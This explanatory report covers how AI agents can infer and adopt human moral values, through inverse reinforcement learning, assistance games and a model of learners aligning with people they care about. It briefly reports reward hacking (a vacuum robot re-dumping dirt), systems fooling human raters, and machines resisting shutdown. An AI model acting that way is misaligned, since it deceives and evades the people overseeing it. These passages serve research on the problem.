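# How an artificial agent can take on moral values from the people it cares about

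## Knowing, serving and holding another person's values

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research on machines that learn what people care about, instead of working from a list a programmer wrote in advance. Most of this research aims to build helpful machines, which work out what somebody prefers and act on it. A smaller body of work concerns machines that would adopt people's moral values as their own, roughly as children do. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) formalized this idea in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. In their model, a learner (a child or machine) sets its own values by moving them towards those of the people it cares about. By moral values they mainly mean trade-offs, such as how much weight a person gives a relative's welfare compared with a stranger's.

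Suppose a woman lends out her household robot at weekends. When her brother and a stranger both ask for it for Saturday afternoon, she sends it to her brother, and within limits she would favour any relative over any stranger. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that some societies regard this preference as nepotism and others as a duty. An engineer therefore can't look up how much the robot should favour relatives.

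The robot knows its owner's values if it can predict her choices, including ones she has not yet faced. This knowledge does not commit the robot to anything, since a swindler could also profit from knowing that she finds it hard to refuse her brother. The robot serves her values if it acts on them for her sake. For example, if her brother and another caller both ring while she is away, it goes to her brother because she would have chosen that. The robot holds her values if it goes to him because its own standard gives family the stronger claim, and it would apply that standard even if it had no owner.

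Nobody could tell the serving robot from the holding robot on a single Saturday. The difference would show if she sold the robot to a neighbour who treats everybody alike. The serving robot would drop the favouritism as soon as it had learned the neighbour's preferences, while the holding robot would keep a view that may now conflict with its owner's. A robot has no brother, but it can hold the general principle that people owe more to their own relatives. This would show in how it judges other people's conduct and how it divides help among them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues locate moral values at this general level. They observe that people in one culture may each prize their own siblings and not the siblings of others.

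### Utility, reward and reinforcement learning

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by an agent's own standards. If the owner's utility is 2 when her brother gets the afternoon and 1 when the stranger does, she prefers to help her brother. Reinforcement learning trains an agent using a related number, the reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, which can be negative. By trial and error it learns a policy (a mapping from states to actions) that gets as much reward as possible over time.

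*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) reports that a growing share of work on moral machines treats moral good as one more goal to write into the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each step. Someone then has to set the rewards for the brother and the stranger, and plausible numbers can produce absurd behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. A household robot rewarded for every hour it spends helping relatives would have a similar reason to work slowly on the brother's shelves.

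### Why copying the owner is not enough

The robot could avoid the numbers by copying its owner's decisions. A network trained on a year of them would predict her action from her situation, and the robot would do whatever the network predicted. It would go to the brother on Saturdays. But a cousin the robot has never met might turn up, two strangers might call at once, or the stranger might have fallen on the stairs while the brother wants a picture hung. A rule like "brother before stranger" does not cover the cousin or the two strangers, and in the case of the fall it gives an answer the owner would reject. Her past choices depended on both her values and the circumstances of each Saturday, and the recording does not separate the two.

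Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues make the same argument about children, who cannot learn case by case how to weigh every set of people in every situation. They hold that moral knowledge made up of behaviours will not extend to new situations. They base this on what learning requires, and did not test it against a machine that learns by copying. A measurement from a non-moral setting gives it some support. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, needed simulated people who could build houses in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. They trained networks to copy 18 recorded sessions by five players. The best network predicted real players' next moves more accurately than any other simulation they tried, but after 20 minutes it had finished 71 per cent of a house on average, compared with 95 per cent for real players. Small mistakes accumulate because one misplaced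 block puts the network in a situation that the recordings do not cover. When the researchers combined this network with a search for moves that brought the house closer to its plan, the figure rose to 91 per cent.

Eighteen sessions is not much to copy from, and a network with far more data would do better. It might even form something like a principle. But the copying objective doesn't require this, and a robot that has to deal with people it has never met needs some understanding of what the behaviour was for.

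### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning targets that directly. It infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Ng and Russell gave the standard early treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted the reward function rather than the policy because it is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. A robot that has learned how much its owner values an hour of help, depending on who gets it and how badly they need it, can work out what to do about the fall on the stairs.

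To infer its owner's values, the robot might compare two hypotheses. Under the first, she favours her brother, assigning a utility of 2 to helping him and 1 to helping a stranger. Under the second, she values both equally. People make mistakes and waver, so a common version of the method assumes that she picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. She would then send the robot to her brother with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, about 73 per cent, under the first hypothesis and 50 per cent under the second. If the robot initially considers the hypotheses equally likely, being sent to her brother one Saturday raises its confidence in favouritism to 59 per cent. Being sent there five Saturdays in a row raises it to 87 per cent.

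If the brother also lives nearer, a third hypothesis, that the owner likes short errands, can predict exactly the same choices as favouritism, and a hundred Saturdays of observation will not distinguish the two. Ng and Russell regarded this as the key difficulty of the problem: a large set of reward functions fits any observed behaviour. Even a function that gives every outcome the same reward fits, because it makes all behaviour optimal. They proposed picking the function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but this does not guarantee that the function is the true one. Background knowledge helps more. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a man who takes a tin of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may like anchovies, or he may like tuna and have misread the tin. An observer who already knows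 that he hates anchovies can favour the second explanation.

Even a perfect reading of everything the owner does would leave most of her values out. She would presumably hate to find a scorpion in her bedroom, to borrow another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, but she has never had occasion to show it. His answer is that values hang together. A woman who gets a flu jab does not find being vaccinated rewarding; she values it because it makes flu less likely. He writes the total value of an outcome $o$ as

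$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is what the outcome is worth in itself and each impact term is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$. An observer who knows the structure can infer the dislike of scorpions from the wish to stay healthy. An observer who ignores it goes wrong in a predictable way. Perhaps afternoons at the brother's are worth nothing to the owner in themselves, and she sends the robot only to patch up a family quarrel. A robot that has entered "afternoons at the brother's" as a reward will keep going there long after the quarrel has ended.

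### Assistance games: serving a value without holding it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot should not adopt its estimate of the owner's reward function as its own. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee". They instead proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which most researchers now call an assistance game. It is the main design in which a machine serves values that it does not hold.

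It is a game for two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward at every step, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ represents the human's preferences. Only the human sees $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$. As it watches the human, it updates these probabilities but not its objective, which is always to get the highest total reward under the true $\theta$.

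The shared reward also changes how the owner should behave. This example adapts one about office supplies from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, keeping their numbers. The owner can give two hours to her brother, two to the stranger, or one to each. The robot watches, and can then give 90 hours to one of them or 50 to each. An hour for the brother is worth $\theta$ and an hour for the stranger $1-\theta$. The true $\theta$ is 0.52, so she slightly favours her brother. If she ignored the robot, she would give her brother both hours, which are worth 1.04, against 1.00 for the even split. Suppose the robot began with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and assumes she is only maximising the value of her own two hours. It can conclude only that $\theta$ is above one half, so it uses the average, 0.75, and gives the brother 90 hours, which are worth 46.8 at the true $\theta$. If she had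 split her two hours, the robot would have inferred that she was close to indifferent and given 50 hours to each, worth 50 in total. She would have lost 0.04 on her own hours and gained 3.2 on the robot's.

A sensible owner will give up a little to teach her robot, and a sensible robot will treat her actions as lessons. Plain inverse reinforcement learning excludes this because it assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there.

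Stuart Russell, one of the design's originators, defends it on grounds of safety. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. The danger he has in mind, as Quanta Magazine (2020) describes it, is machines that pursue fixed goals of their own and try to stop people from switching them off. A robot that is certain the brother comes first gains nothing from letting the owner call it back at the door, but a robot that might be wrong about her can learn what she wants from the fact that she is calling it back.

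Laidlaw and colleagues compare assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a system's outputs and the system learns to produce whatever gets high ratings. Such a system can get higher ratings by fooling its raters. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so creating a false impression of success doesn't increase it. Their Minecraft assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see, out of more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for a skilled human helper. They were struck by how it responded to correction. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them. The study did not include an assistant trained on human ratings, so it did not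 test the claimed advantage over that method, particularly on deception. A house plan is also much more clear-cut than a person's view about family and strangers, because every block is either right or wrong.

The practical obstacle is computation, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that avoids this problem. In these games, the human chooses an action for what it will reveal, the robot interprets the action with that in mind, and the robot learns the goal in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning methods for a repeated version of the game.

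*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic complaint. The robot is uncertain which utility function the owner has, but it never doubts that a utility function is the right way to describe what she values. The design also turns facts about how she behaves into norms for how the robot should behave. This second part of the complaint is the more serious one for moral values. An assistance game treats a taste for coffee and a preference for kin in the same way, as parts of $\theta$. If the owner is unfair to strangers, the robot will competently treat them unfairly on her behalf.

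The coffee remark is also less decisive than it looks. A robot that wanted coffee would compete with its owner for the pot, but one that counted strangers' welfare by its own standards would not, though it might object to an errand. Whether that is a defect or the intended result depends on how much one trusts the owner and how much one trusts the robot. At least one large developer, Anthropic, wants its models both to act according to good values and not to undermine human oversight, as its summary of *Claude's Constitution* states. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that good judgement in new situations requires broad principles rather than mechanical rule-following, which is close to the case against copying. But those values come from a written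 text, not from people to whom the system has any attachment.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that machines could get their values from people the way children do in their 2017 model, and they think this fits well with assistance games. It fits only in part, because although both designs need a machine that can infer values from conduct, the learner in the model then changes its own values to match, and assistance games are designed to avoid that step. It is unclear what objective would make a robot take that step, or whose values it would move towards if its owner and her brother disagreed about what strangers are owed. If it did come to favour family because its owner does, it is also unclear whether it would have a moral view or only a copy of hers. Philosophers dispute much the same question about people who accept a moral claim on someone else's word. Knoks and Slavkovik object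 that systems trained on human feedback can give no real justification for a decision beyond having maximized the reward. A robot rewarded for resembling its owner may be unable to give a stranger any better justification.

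## Inferring the moral weights behind people's choices

Before a robot can bring its values closer to its owner's, it has to find out what hers are. It can't observe them directly; it sees only that she gave the afternoon to her brother and not to the stranger. Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, quotes David Hume's remark that there is "no taste of goodness, and no smell of evil". The first half of the 2017 model uses a person's visible choices to infer their moral weights, a short list of numbers that describe their moral theory. It consists of a formula that turns moral weights into choices and a procedure for running the formula backwards.

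### A utility function with other people in it

The formula starts from welfare. $R_i(s)$ measures how well off person $i$ is in state $s$, with every kind of benefit and harm converted to a single scale. A completely selfish person's utility is just her own welfare. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add other people's:

$$U_i(s) = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i(s) + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,R_j(s)$$

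Here $\gamma_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the owner takes other people into account overall, while $\alpha_{ij}$ is her concern for a particular person $j$. The function is called recursive because one person's utility includes other people's utilities. A modeller can repeat the step, so that the owner also counts the welfare of the people her brother cares about, but the simulations stop after one round.

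If the owner needed a separate $\alpha$ for everybody, she would have no view about anyone new. The model therefore derives concern from relationships. It has six moral principles, each with a weight $w^p$, and a function $f^p(i,j)$ that equals 1 if the relationship holds between $i$ and $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Concern is then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j),$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is attachment, the part that comes from feeling for the person. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is whatever remains after the weight on self. The table shows invented weights for the owner. Her brother has never traded favours with her, and the stranger belongs to none of her groups.

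| Moral principle | When it applies | Owner's weight | Brother | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | The person is oneself | 0.50 | – | – |
| Kin | The two are related | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| In-group | They share a nationality, religion or other affiliation that their culture treats as morally relevant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| All people | Always, between two different people | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
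| Direct reciprocity | They cooperate with each other, as friends and neighbours do | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Both belong to a wider cooperative community | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Concern, without attachment | | | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The weight on self has more influence than the table suggests, because raising it both lowers $\gamma$ and leaves less weight for the principles that make up concern. If the owner put 0.75 on herself and halved everything else, her concern for her brother would fall to 0.2 and $\gamma$ to 0.25. She would then help him at her own expense only if he gained more than 15 times what she lost, compared with 2.5 times under the weights in the table.

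### What one choice reveals

Those thresholds come from a choice that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use in their simulations. A person can do nothing, or pay $A$ to give somebody else $A+B$. Say the owner can keep the robot on Saturday or lend it. Lending is worth $-(1-\gamma)A + \gamma\alpha(A+B)$ to her and keeping it is worth nothing, so lending is the better option when

$$\frac{\gamma\alpha}{1-\gamma} > \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

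Suppose the loan costs her 10 and benefits the borrower by 30. The right-hand side is one third. The left-hand side is 0.4 for her brother and 0.1 for the stranger, so she lends to her brother but not to the stranger.

A robot that saw her lend to her brother, and assumed she never makes mistakes, would learn only that the left-hand side exceeds one third. If she puts 0.5 on herself, her concern for him must be above 0.33, but if she puts 0.4 on herself, it need only be above 0.22. The robot can't tell from the loan whether she is a generous woman or a selfish one who is especially fond of her brother.

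Another choice in the simulations avoids this problem. The actor gives $A$ to one person or $A+B$ to another, and her own welfare doesn't change. She gives the smaller benefit to her brother if $\alpha_{\text{brother}}A > \alpha_{\text{stranger}}(A+B)$, which doesn't depend on $\gamma$. The owner would send the robot to her brother unless the stranger would gain more than four times as much. A robot that saw both kinds of choice could begin to separate her selfishness from her favouritism.

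As in most inverse reinforcement learning, the model allows for noisy choices, and a number $\beta$ sets how consistent the person is. If lending is better than keeping by $\Delta U$, the owner lends with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta U})$. At $\beta = 0$ she picks each option half the time, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the better one more often. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5.

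Suppose the robot is unsure whether its owner has the weights in the table or is more impartial. The impartial woman also puts 0.5 on herself, but she puts 0.3 on all people, nothing on kin or in-group, and 0.1 on each kind of reciprocity. Lending to the brother is worth $+1$ to the woman in the table and $-0.5$ to the impartial one. At $\beta = 5$ the woman in the table would lend 99 per cent of the time and the impartial woman 8 per cent, so if the robot began undecided, one loan would make it 93 per cent confident that its owner favours family. A refusal would instead cut that confidence from 50 per cent to below 1 per cent. At $\beta = 1$ a loan is weaker evidence, because the impartial woman would lend 38 per cent of the time, and it would make the robot only 66 per cent confident.

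The noise at $\beta = 5$ is mild compared with the stakes in the simulations, where $A$ and $B$ each average 10. With the weights in the table, only about one in twenty of the owner's decisions about lending to her brother would go against her own values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe children's evidence as sparse and noisy. Their simulated learner does see few choices from most people, but those choices contain fairly little noise.

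### Estimating a person with help from her group

Working with principles already makes the task smaller. In a society of 20 people there are 380 separate concerns, one for each person's view of each other person, but only 120 moral weights. Hierarchical Bayesian inference makes it smaller again by assuming that people in the same group tend to have similar weights. Each person's weights vary around a group norm:

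$$W_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(W^g_{\text{norm}}, \Sigma^g)$$

$W_i$ is the list of person $i$'s weights, $W^g_{\text{norm}}$ is the average list in her group $g$, and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members differ. Nobody tells the learner the norm. It estimates the norm and the individuals together, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(W, W_{\text{norm}} \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(\text{choices} \mid W)\;P(W \mid W_{\text{norm}})\;P(W_{\text{norm}})$$

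The first factor on the right measures how likely the observed choices would be if people had these weights. The second measures how typical the weights would be of the group, and the third how plausible such a norm was to begin with. Each choice a villager makes therefore gives the learner a little evidence about the village, and through that about villagers the learner has hardly seen.

For example, suppose a learner has inferred that villagers give kin an average weight of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between villagers. It then meets a villager whose first few choices suggest a weight of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.10. Weighting the two figures by their precision gives an estimate of 0.26, so the learner still treats her as a mostly typical villager. If further choices still suggest 0.10 and narrow the error to 0.025, the estimate drops to 0.14.

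This greatly reduces how much the learner needs to observe when people resemble their neighbours, but it misleads the learner about people who don't. If a woman treats strangers as well as family in a village where nobody else does, the learner will think she is more conventional than she is until it has seen a lot of her behaviour. That matters if the learner ought to be picking up her values. How strongly the norm affects the learner's estimate depends on $\Sigma^g$, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fixed in advance, although they note that a learner could infer that some groups are more diverse than others.

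### What the simulated learner recovered

They tried the procedure on a made-up society of 20 agents in two groups, where each agent had exactly one relative. They told the learner who was related to whom and who belonged to which group. Along with the weights, it had to infer who had a reciprocal relationship with whom and who belonged to the wider cooperative community. They gave it 500, 1,000 or 2,000 observed choices, all different, and skewed them towards its own kin and in-group because children mostly see the people around them. Of the first 500 observations, 223 were of two kin, 212 were of the other eight members of the in-group, and 65 were of the ten agents in the other group.

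The learner quickly recovered the moral weights of its kin and in-group. It stayed quite uncertain about the out-group, and even after 2,000 observations it had seen each outsider choose only 23 to 35 times. It also soon identified the members of the cooperative community, but it was slower to find direct reciprocal relationships and made more mistakes about them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of those relationships. The learner had to infer community membership for 20 agents, but direct relationships for the 190 possible pairs of them.

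So the procedure can work, at least when the learner's assumptions are correct. The learner interpreted the agents' choices using the same formulas that produced them, with the same six principles and the same $\beta$. It also knew the exact size of every gain and loss, whereas the robot doesn't know how much an afternoon of shelf-building would mean to the brother. The simulation didn't include a learner without the group norm for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the hierarchy.

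### Trying the inference on human judgements

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) later made that comparison with real people in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each session has 13 dilemmas involving 20 kinds of character, such as an elderly man or a female doctor. The researchers translated the characters and circumstances into 18 features, like "old" or "crossing on a red light", and gave each respondent a weight for each feature. These weights varied around a group norm, as in the 2017 model, but the learner could now also use correlations between them. If people in a group who prize infants also tend to prize pregnant women, the learner can use one weight to help estimate the other.

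Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each respondent's first eight judgements and predicted the remaining five. Its predictions steadily improved as they raised the number of respondents from 4 to 128. A version that treated every respondent in isolation did not improve, because it could learn about each person only from that person's eight judgements. The hierarchical model also predicted better than a version that gave all respondents the same weights. This is good evidence that the group norm helps predict real people's judgements, but it is not evidence for the six principles, because the people in the Moral Machine's dilemmas are not related to the respondent.

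People may infer each other's moral weights in a similar way. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants played a series of games in which one player chose between two ways of dividing payoffs and another predicted the choice. After each round, the predictor saw what the chooser had done. A Bayesian model that updated probabilities across a continuous range of possible weights matched people's predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sorted choosers into types such as selfish or generous. People seem to treat generosity as a matter of degree, as the 2017 model requires.

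Predictors don't start with an accurate picture of how people typically choose, though. They rightly expected choosers to care mainly about themselves, and on average choosers weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. But predictors also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the choosers' behaviour showed the reverse. A learner with that expectation would need extra evidence to correct it.

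### Other values that fit the same choices

More observation does not always reveal whether someone's choices come from a moral principle or a personal attachment. In the simulated society each agent has one relative, so suppose an owner's only family is her brother. Her concern for him is 0.4 if her kin weight is 0.2 and she has no attachment to him, and it is also 0.4 if her kin weight is zero and her attachment is 0.2. (In the second case, the 0.2 taken from her kin weight can go to direct reciprocity, provided she deals with nobody to whom that applies.) She makes the same choices in both cases, but in the first she thinks that people owe more to their relatives, and in the second she simply loves her brother. A robot that mistook the second case for the first would treat her affection as a moral principle and apply it to other people's families.

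The simulated learner does not have this problem, because the 20 agents' concerns come only from their weights and relationships, and the learner considers no other source. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge a version of it in their discussion. Someone who is kind to a few members of another group may have little bias against that group, or a strong bias with a few exceptions. They mention the excuse "Some of my best friends are black!" and add that the person may be confused about his own motives.

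Leaving a motive out of the model does further damage. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 possible utility functions and warn that a function can only find the motives it has terms for. If it has no term for altruism, for example, concern for others shows up as dislike of inequality. The 2017 function has no term for inequality, and its choices about helping are badly suited to revealing one. Take a woman who weights her own welfare by $a$ and a stranger's by $b$, but who also loses $e$ for every unit by which she is worse off than he is. If the two start level, helping leaves her behind by $2A+B$, so to her it is worth

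$$-aA + b(A+B) - e(2A+B) = -(a+e)A + (b-e)(A+B).$$

It would be worth exactly the same to a more selfish woman with no envy. The learner would infer with growing confidence that the envious woman cares little for strangers, and it would be wrong about why she refuses to help them.

The designer's list of principles determines which mistakes of this kind are possible. Six principles are few enough to learn from little data, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that too much built-in structure may fail to capture the moral theories people really have. In their example, a parent may favour her own child at home but must treat all the children alike when she chaperones a school trip. Since the model has one set of weights per person, it would have to average her weights across the two settings. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*,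 see a similar weakness in moral psychology more broadly, where experiments often identify relevant principles but fail to predict what people do when the principles conflict. They propose training a flexible machine-learning model on a very large set of judgements, then using it to improve a simpler model that people can still interpret. This may reveal principles that no designer thought of, though it needs far more data than one household could supply.

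The learner also has to assume something about how values lead to actions, and $\beta$ is part of that assumption. Suppose an owner who puts a weight of 0.5 on herself can pay 1 to give her brother 3, and does so 73 per cent of the time. Her concern for him is about 0.47 if $\beta$ is 5, but 1.0, the highest the model allows, if $\beta$ is 1. The 2017 learner had the right value of $\beta$. For real people there may be no right value, as Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They think no realistic model of human choice will be free of error, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or large error in the inferred values. They cite experiments in which faulty models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

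A learner can't solve this problem by inferring how a person chooses from the same behaviour it uses to infer what she wants. Skalse and Abate point to theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a system that learns both at once always has degenerate solutions available, even if it favours simple explanations. For instance, it might interpret every mistake as something the person wanted.

Watching someone in several different environments reduces the ambiguity, and the 2017 learner benefits from seeing choices that vary in who is involved and what is at stake. The speed of a choice may also help. Kim and colleagues found that American respondents took longer over dilemmas where their model's predictions were less certain, so a quick decision suggests that one option was clearly better for that person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose using what people say, too. A learner that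 heard "Family comes first!" would infer that the weight on kin is higher than the others. They also imagine a learner that asks about unclear cases. The robot could ask its owner whether a neighbour ought to put his own brother first, since her affection for her own brother should not affect her answer. She might still give a self-serving answer, but it would be a kind of evidence that the robot can't get from watching how she spends her Saturdays.

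### Values that nobody has had occasion to show

A machine would also have to predict values that its owner has never had a chance to show, like her dislike of scorpions. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, and it gets worse as machines become more capable. A system that picks songs needs to know its user's taste in music, but one that could affect almost anything would need to know how people value events that have never happened.

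Statistics can sometimes predict what a person will want in a new situation. De Font-Reaulx grants that Spotify predicts whether he will like a band he has never heard by comparing him with other listeners. He doubts that this would work for circumstances peculiar to one person's life, and for unprecedented events there is no data from other people to use. Yet people make such predictions easily. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

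He credits the links between values, like the one between a flu jab and not having flu. In his formula for value, the impact of an outcome $o$ on a further outcome $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big],$$

where the probabilities are the person's own. If the owner values being stung at $-50$ and not being stung at 0, and thinks a scorpion in her room would raise the risk from nothing to 20 per cent, then the scorpion has an impact of $-10$. The robot can work this out without ever seeing her meet one. The same reasoning gives it her view of a new epidemic or a failed power grid.

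This answer works well for things that people want as means to something else. It also supplies what the 2017 model takes as given, which is how much an outcome raises or lowers somebody's welfare. It helps much less with the moral weights. The owner may value strangers' welfare for its own sake, and then the robot can't derive her weight on all people from her wish to stay healthy or from any other value it has already found. For these weights, the robot uses the six principles to generalize. Once it knows her weight on kin, it can predict how she would treat a cousin who has just arrived from abroad.

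The argument also leaves behaviour ambiguous, because inferring one value from another requires knowing the person's beliefs, which are hidden too. An owner who never lends her robot to strangers may care little about them, or she may care about them but be convinced that they would break it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, and gives the example of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. A robot could follow the smoker's actual wish or the wish he would have if he knew the facts. If the owner avoids strangers because she wrongly believes that most of them are thieves, a robot about to adopt her values faces the same choice.

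## An objective that draws a learner toward the people it values

Working out its owner's moral weights does not give a robot a reason to adopt them. External alignment would, because it is a meta-value (a preference about which values to hold) that makes a learner want its own moral weights to be close to those of the people it cares about. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put it as "We value the values of those we value".

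### A penalty for disagreement

They turn this into a score that the learner tries to raise as high as it can:

$$U_{\text{external}}(w_L \mid \hat w_L) = -\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}(\hat w_L) \sum_p \left(w_L^p - w_i^p\right)^2$$

Here $w_L$ is the list of moral weights the learner is considering, $\hat w_L$ is the list it currently holds, and $w_i$ is its estimate of person $i$'s list. The inner sum adds up the squared differences between the learner's weights and that person's across the moral principles. The outer sum multiplies each person's total by $\alpha_{L,i}$, the learner's concern for them. If a child has a concern of 2 for her mother, and gives kin a weight of 0.2 where her mother gives 0.5, that difference adds $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$ to the child's score. The best possible score is zero, which means full agreement with everyone the learner cares about.

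Because of the concern term, the same lesson can have different effects depending on who teaches it. Punishment is one example that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention. If a child's mother and an adult she doesn't know punish her for the same thing, both reveal something about their own moral views, but the child has much more reason to move towards her mother's. A child who learned only from the unpleasantness would treat the two punishments alike.

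To find the learner's best weights, suppose its concern for each person is positive and doesn't change. The weight on kin appears only in the kin terms, so we can solve for each principle separately. The derivative of the score with respect to $w_L^p$ is $-2\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}(w_L^p - w_i^p)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$w_L^p = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}\, w_i^p}{\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}}.$$

The second derivative, $-2\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}$, is negative, so this is a maximum. The learner does best when its weights are the average of other people's weights, with each person counted in proportion to the learner's concern for them. If everybody's weights are positive and add up to 1, the same is true of the learner's.

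Only the proportions of the learner's concern for different people matter, since doubling every concern leaves the average unchanged. But if the learner cares about nobody, every list of weights scores zero and the objective gives it no direction, so it needs an initial attachment. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that children have a primitive attachment to a caregiver. A machine would need some engineered equivalent.

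The averaging comes from squaring the differences. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say they are not committed to squares and that absolute differences would leave their main results intact. But the choice affects how readily a learner compromises. With absolute differences, the best weight on each principle is a weighted median, so if one person has more than half of the learner's total concern, that person's values alone determine the learner's.

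### From one person's values to other people's

The learner's concern for people depends partly on its own weights, so adopting somebody's values changes whom it cares about and therefore the average it moves towards. A small example, constructed for this report and not taken from the 2017 paper, shows the result. It uses three moral principles (kin, in-group and all people) and leaves out self and the two kinds of reciprocity.

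A child has a caregiver, C, who is both kin and a member of her in-group. C's weights on the three principles are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). J is in the child's in-group but unrelated to her, and has weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). K is an outsider with the impartial weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The child starts with no moral weights and an attachment of 1 to C.

In the first round she cares only about C, so she copies C's weights exactly. But C gives some weight to the in-group and to people in general, and the child now does as well. Her concern for J becomes $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$ and her concern for K becomes 0.1. Her concern for C rises to 2.0, because all three principles now apply on top of the attachment. Her next weight on kin is therefore

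$$\frac{2.0 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{2.0 + 0.5 + 0.1} = 0.427.$$

| Round | Concern for C | Concern for J | Concern for K | Kin | In-group | All people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.427 | 0.408 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.413 | 0.403 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.410 | 0.401 | 0.189 |
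| Resting point | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.409 | 0.401 | 0.190 |

The child ends up giving people in general almost twice the weight that C does, though nobody told her to listen to K. C's slight regard for outsiders brought K into the average, and K's views then increased that regard.

A stronger attachment keeps her closer to C. With an attachment of 10 she settles near (0.483, 0.401, 0.116). With an attachment of 0.1 she settles near (0.352, 0.394, 0.253) and puts her in-group ahead of her family, which C does not. (These attachments can push concern above 1, the ceiling in the model's formula for helping. That does no harm here, where only proportions count.)

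The number of people the learner knows also matters, because the objective adds up concern over everybody. Suppose the child's attachment to C is 1 again, but there are eight people like J and ten like K. She now settles near (0.212, 0.345, 0.442). Her concern for each outsider is only 0.44, but ten of them together outweigh C by more than two to one, so she comes to put people in general first even though she was raised to put family first. A machine might deal with thousands of people, and an attachment strong enough to dominate in one household would then have little effect. A designer would have to scale it up or limit how much a crowd can contribute.

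In the original example, the child ends with the same values wherever she starts. If she began with K's values and the same attachment to C, she would still end at (0.409, 0.401, 0.190). Her existing views affect the result only by influencing whom she cares about. If she lost her attachment to C and formed an equally strong one to K, she would drift to about (0.248, 0.287, 0.466).

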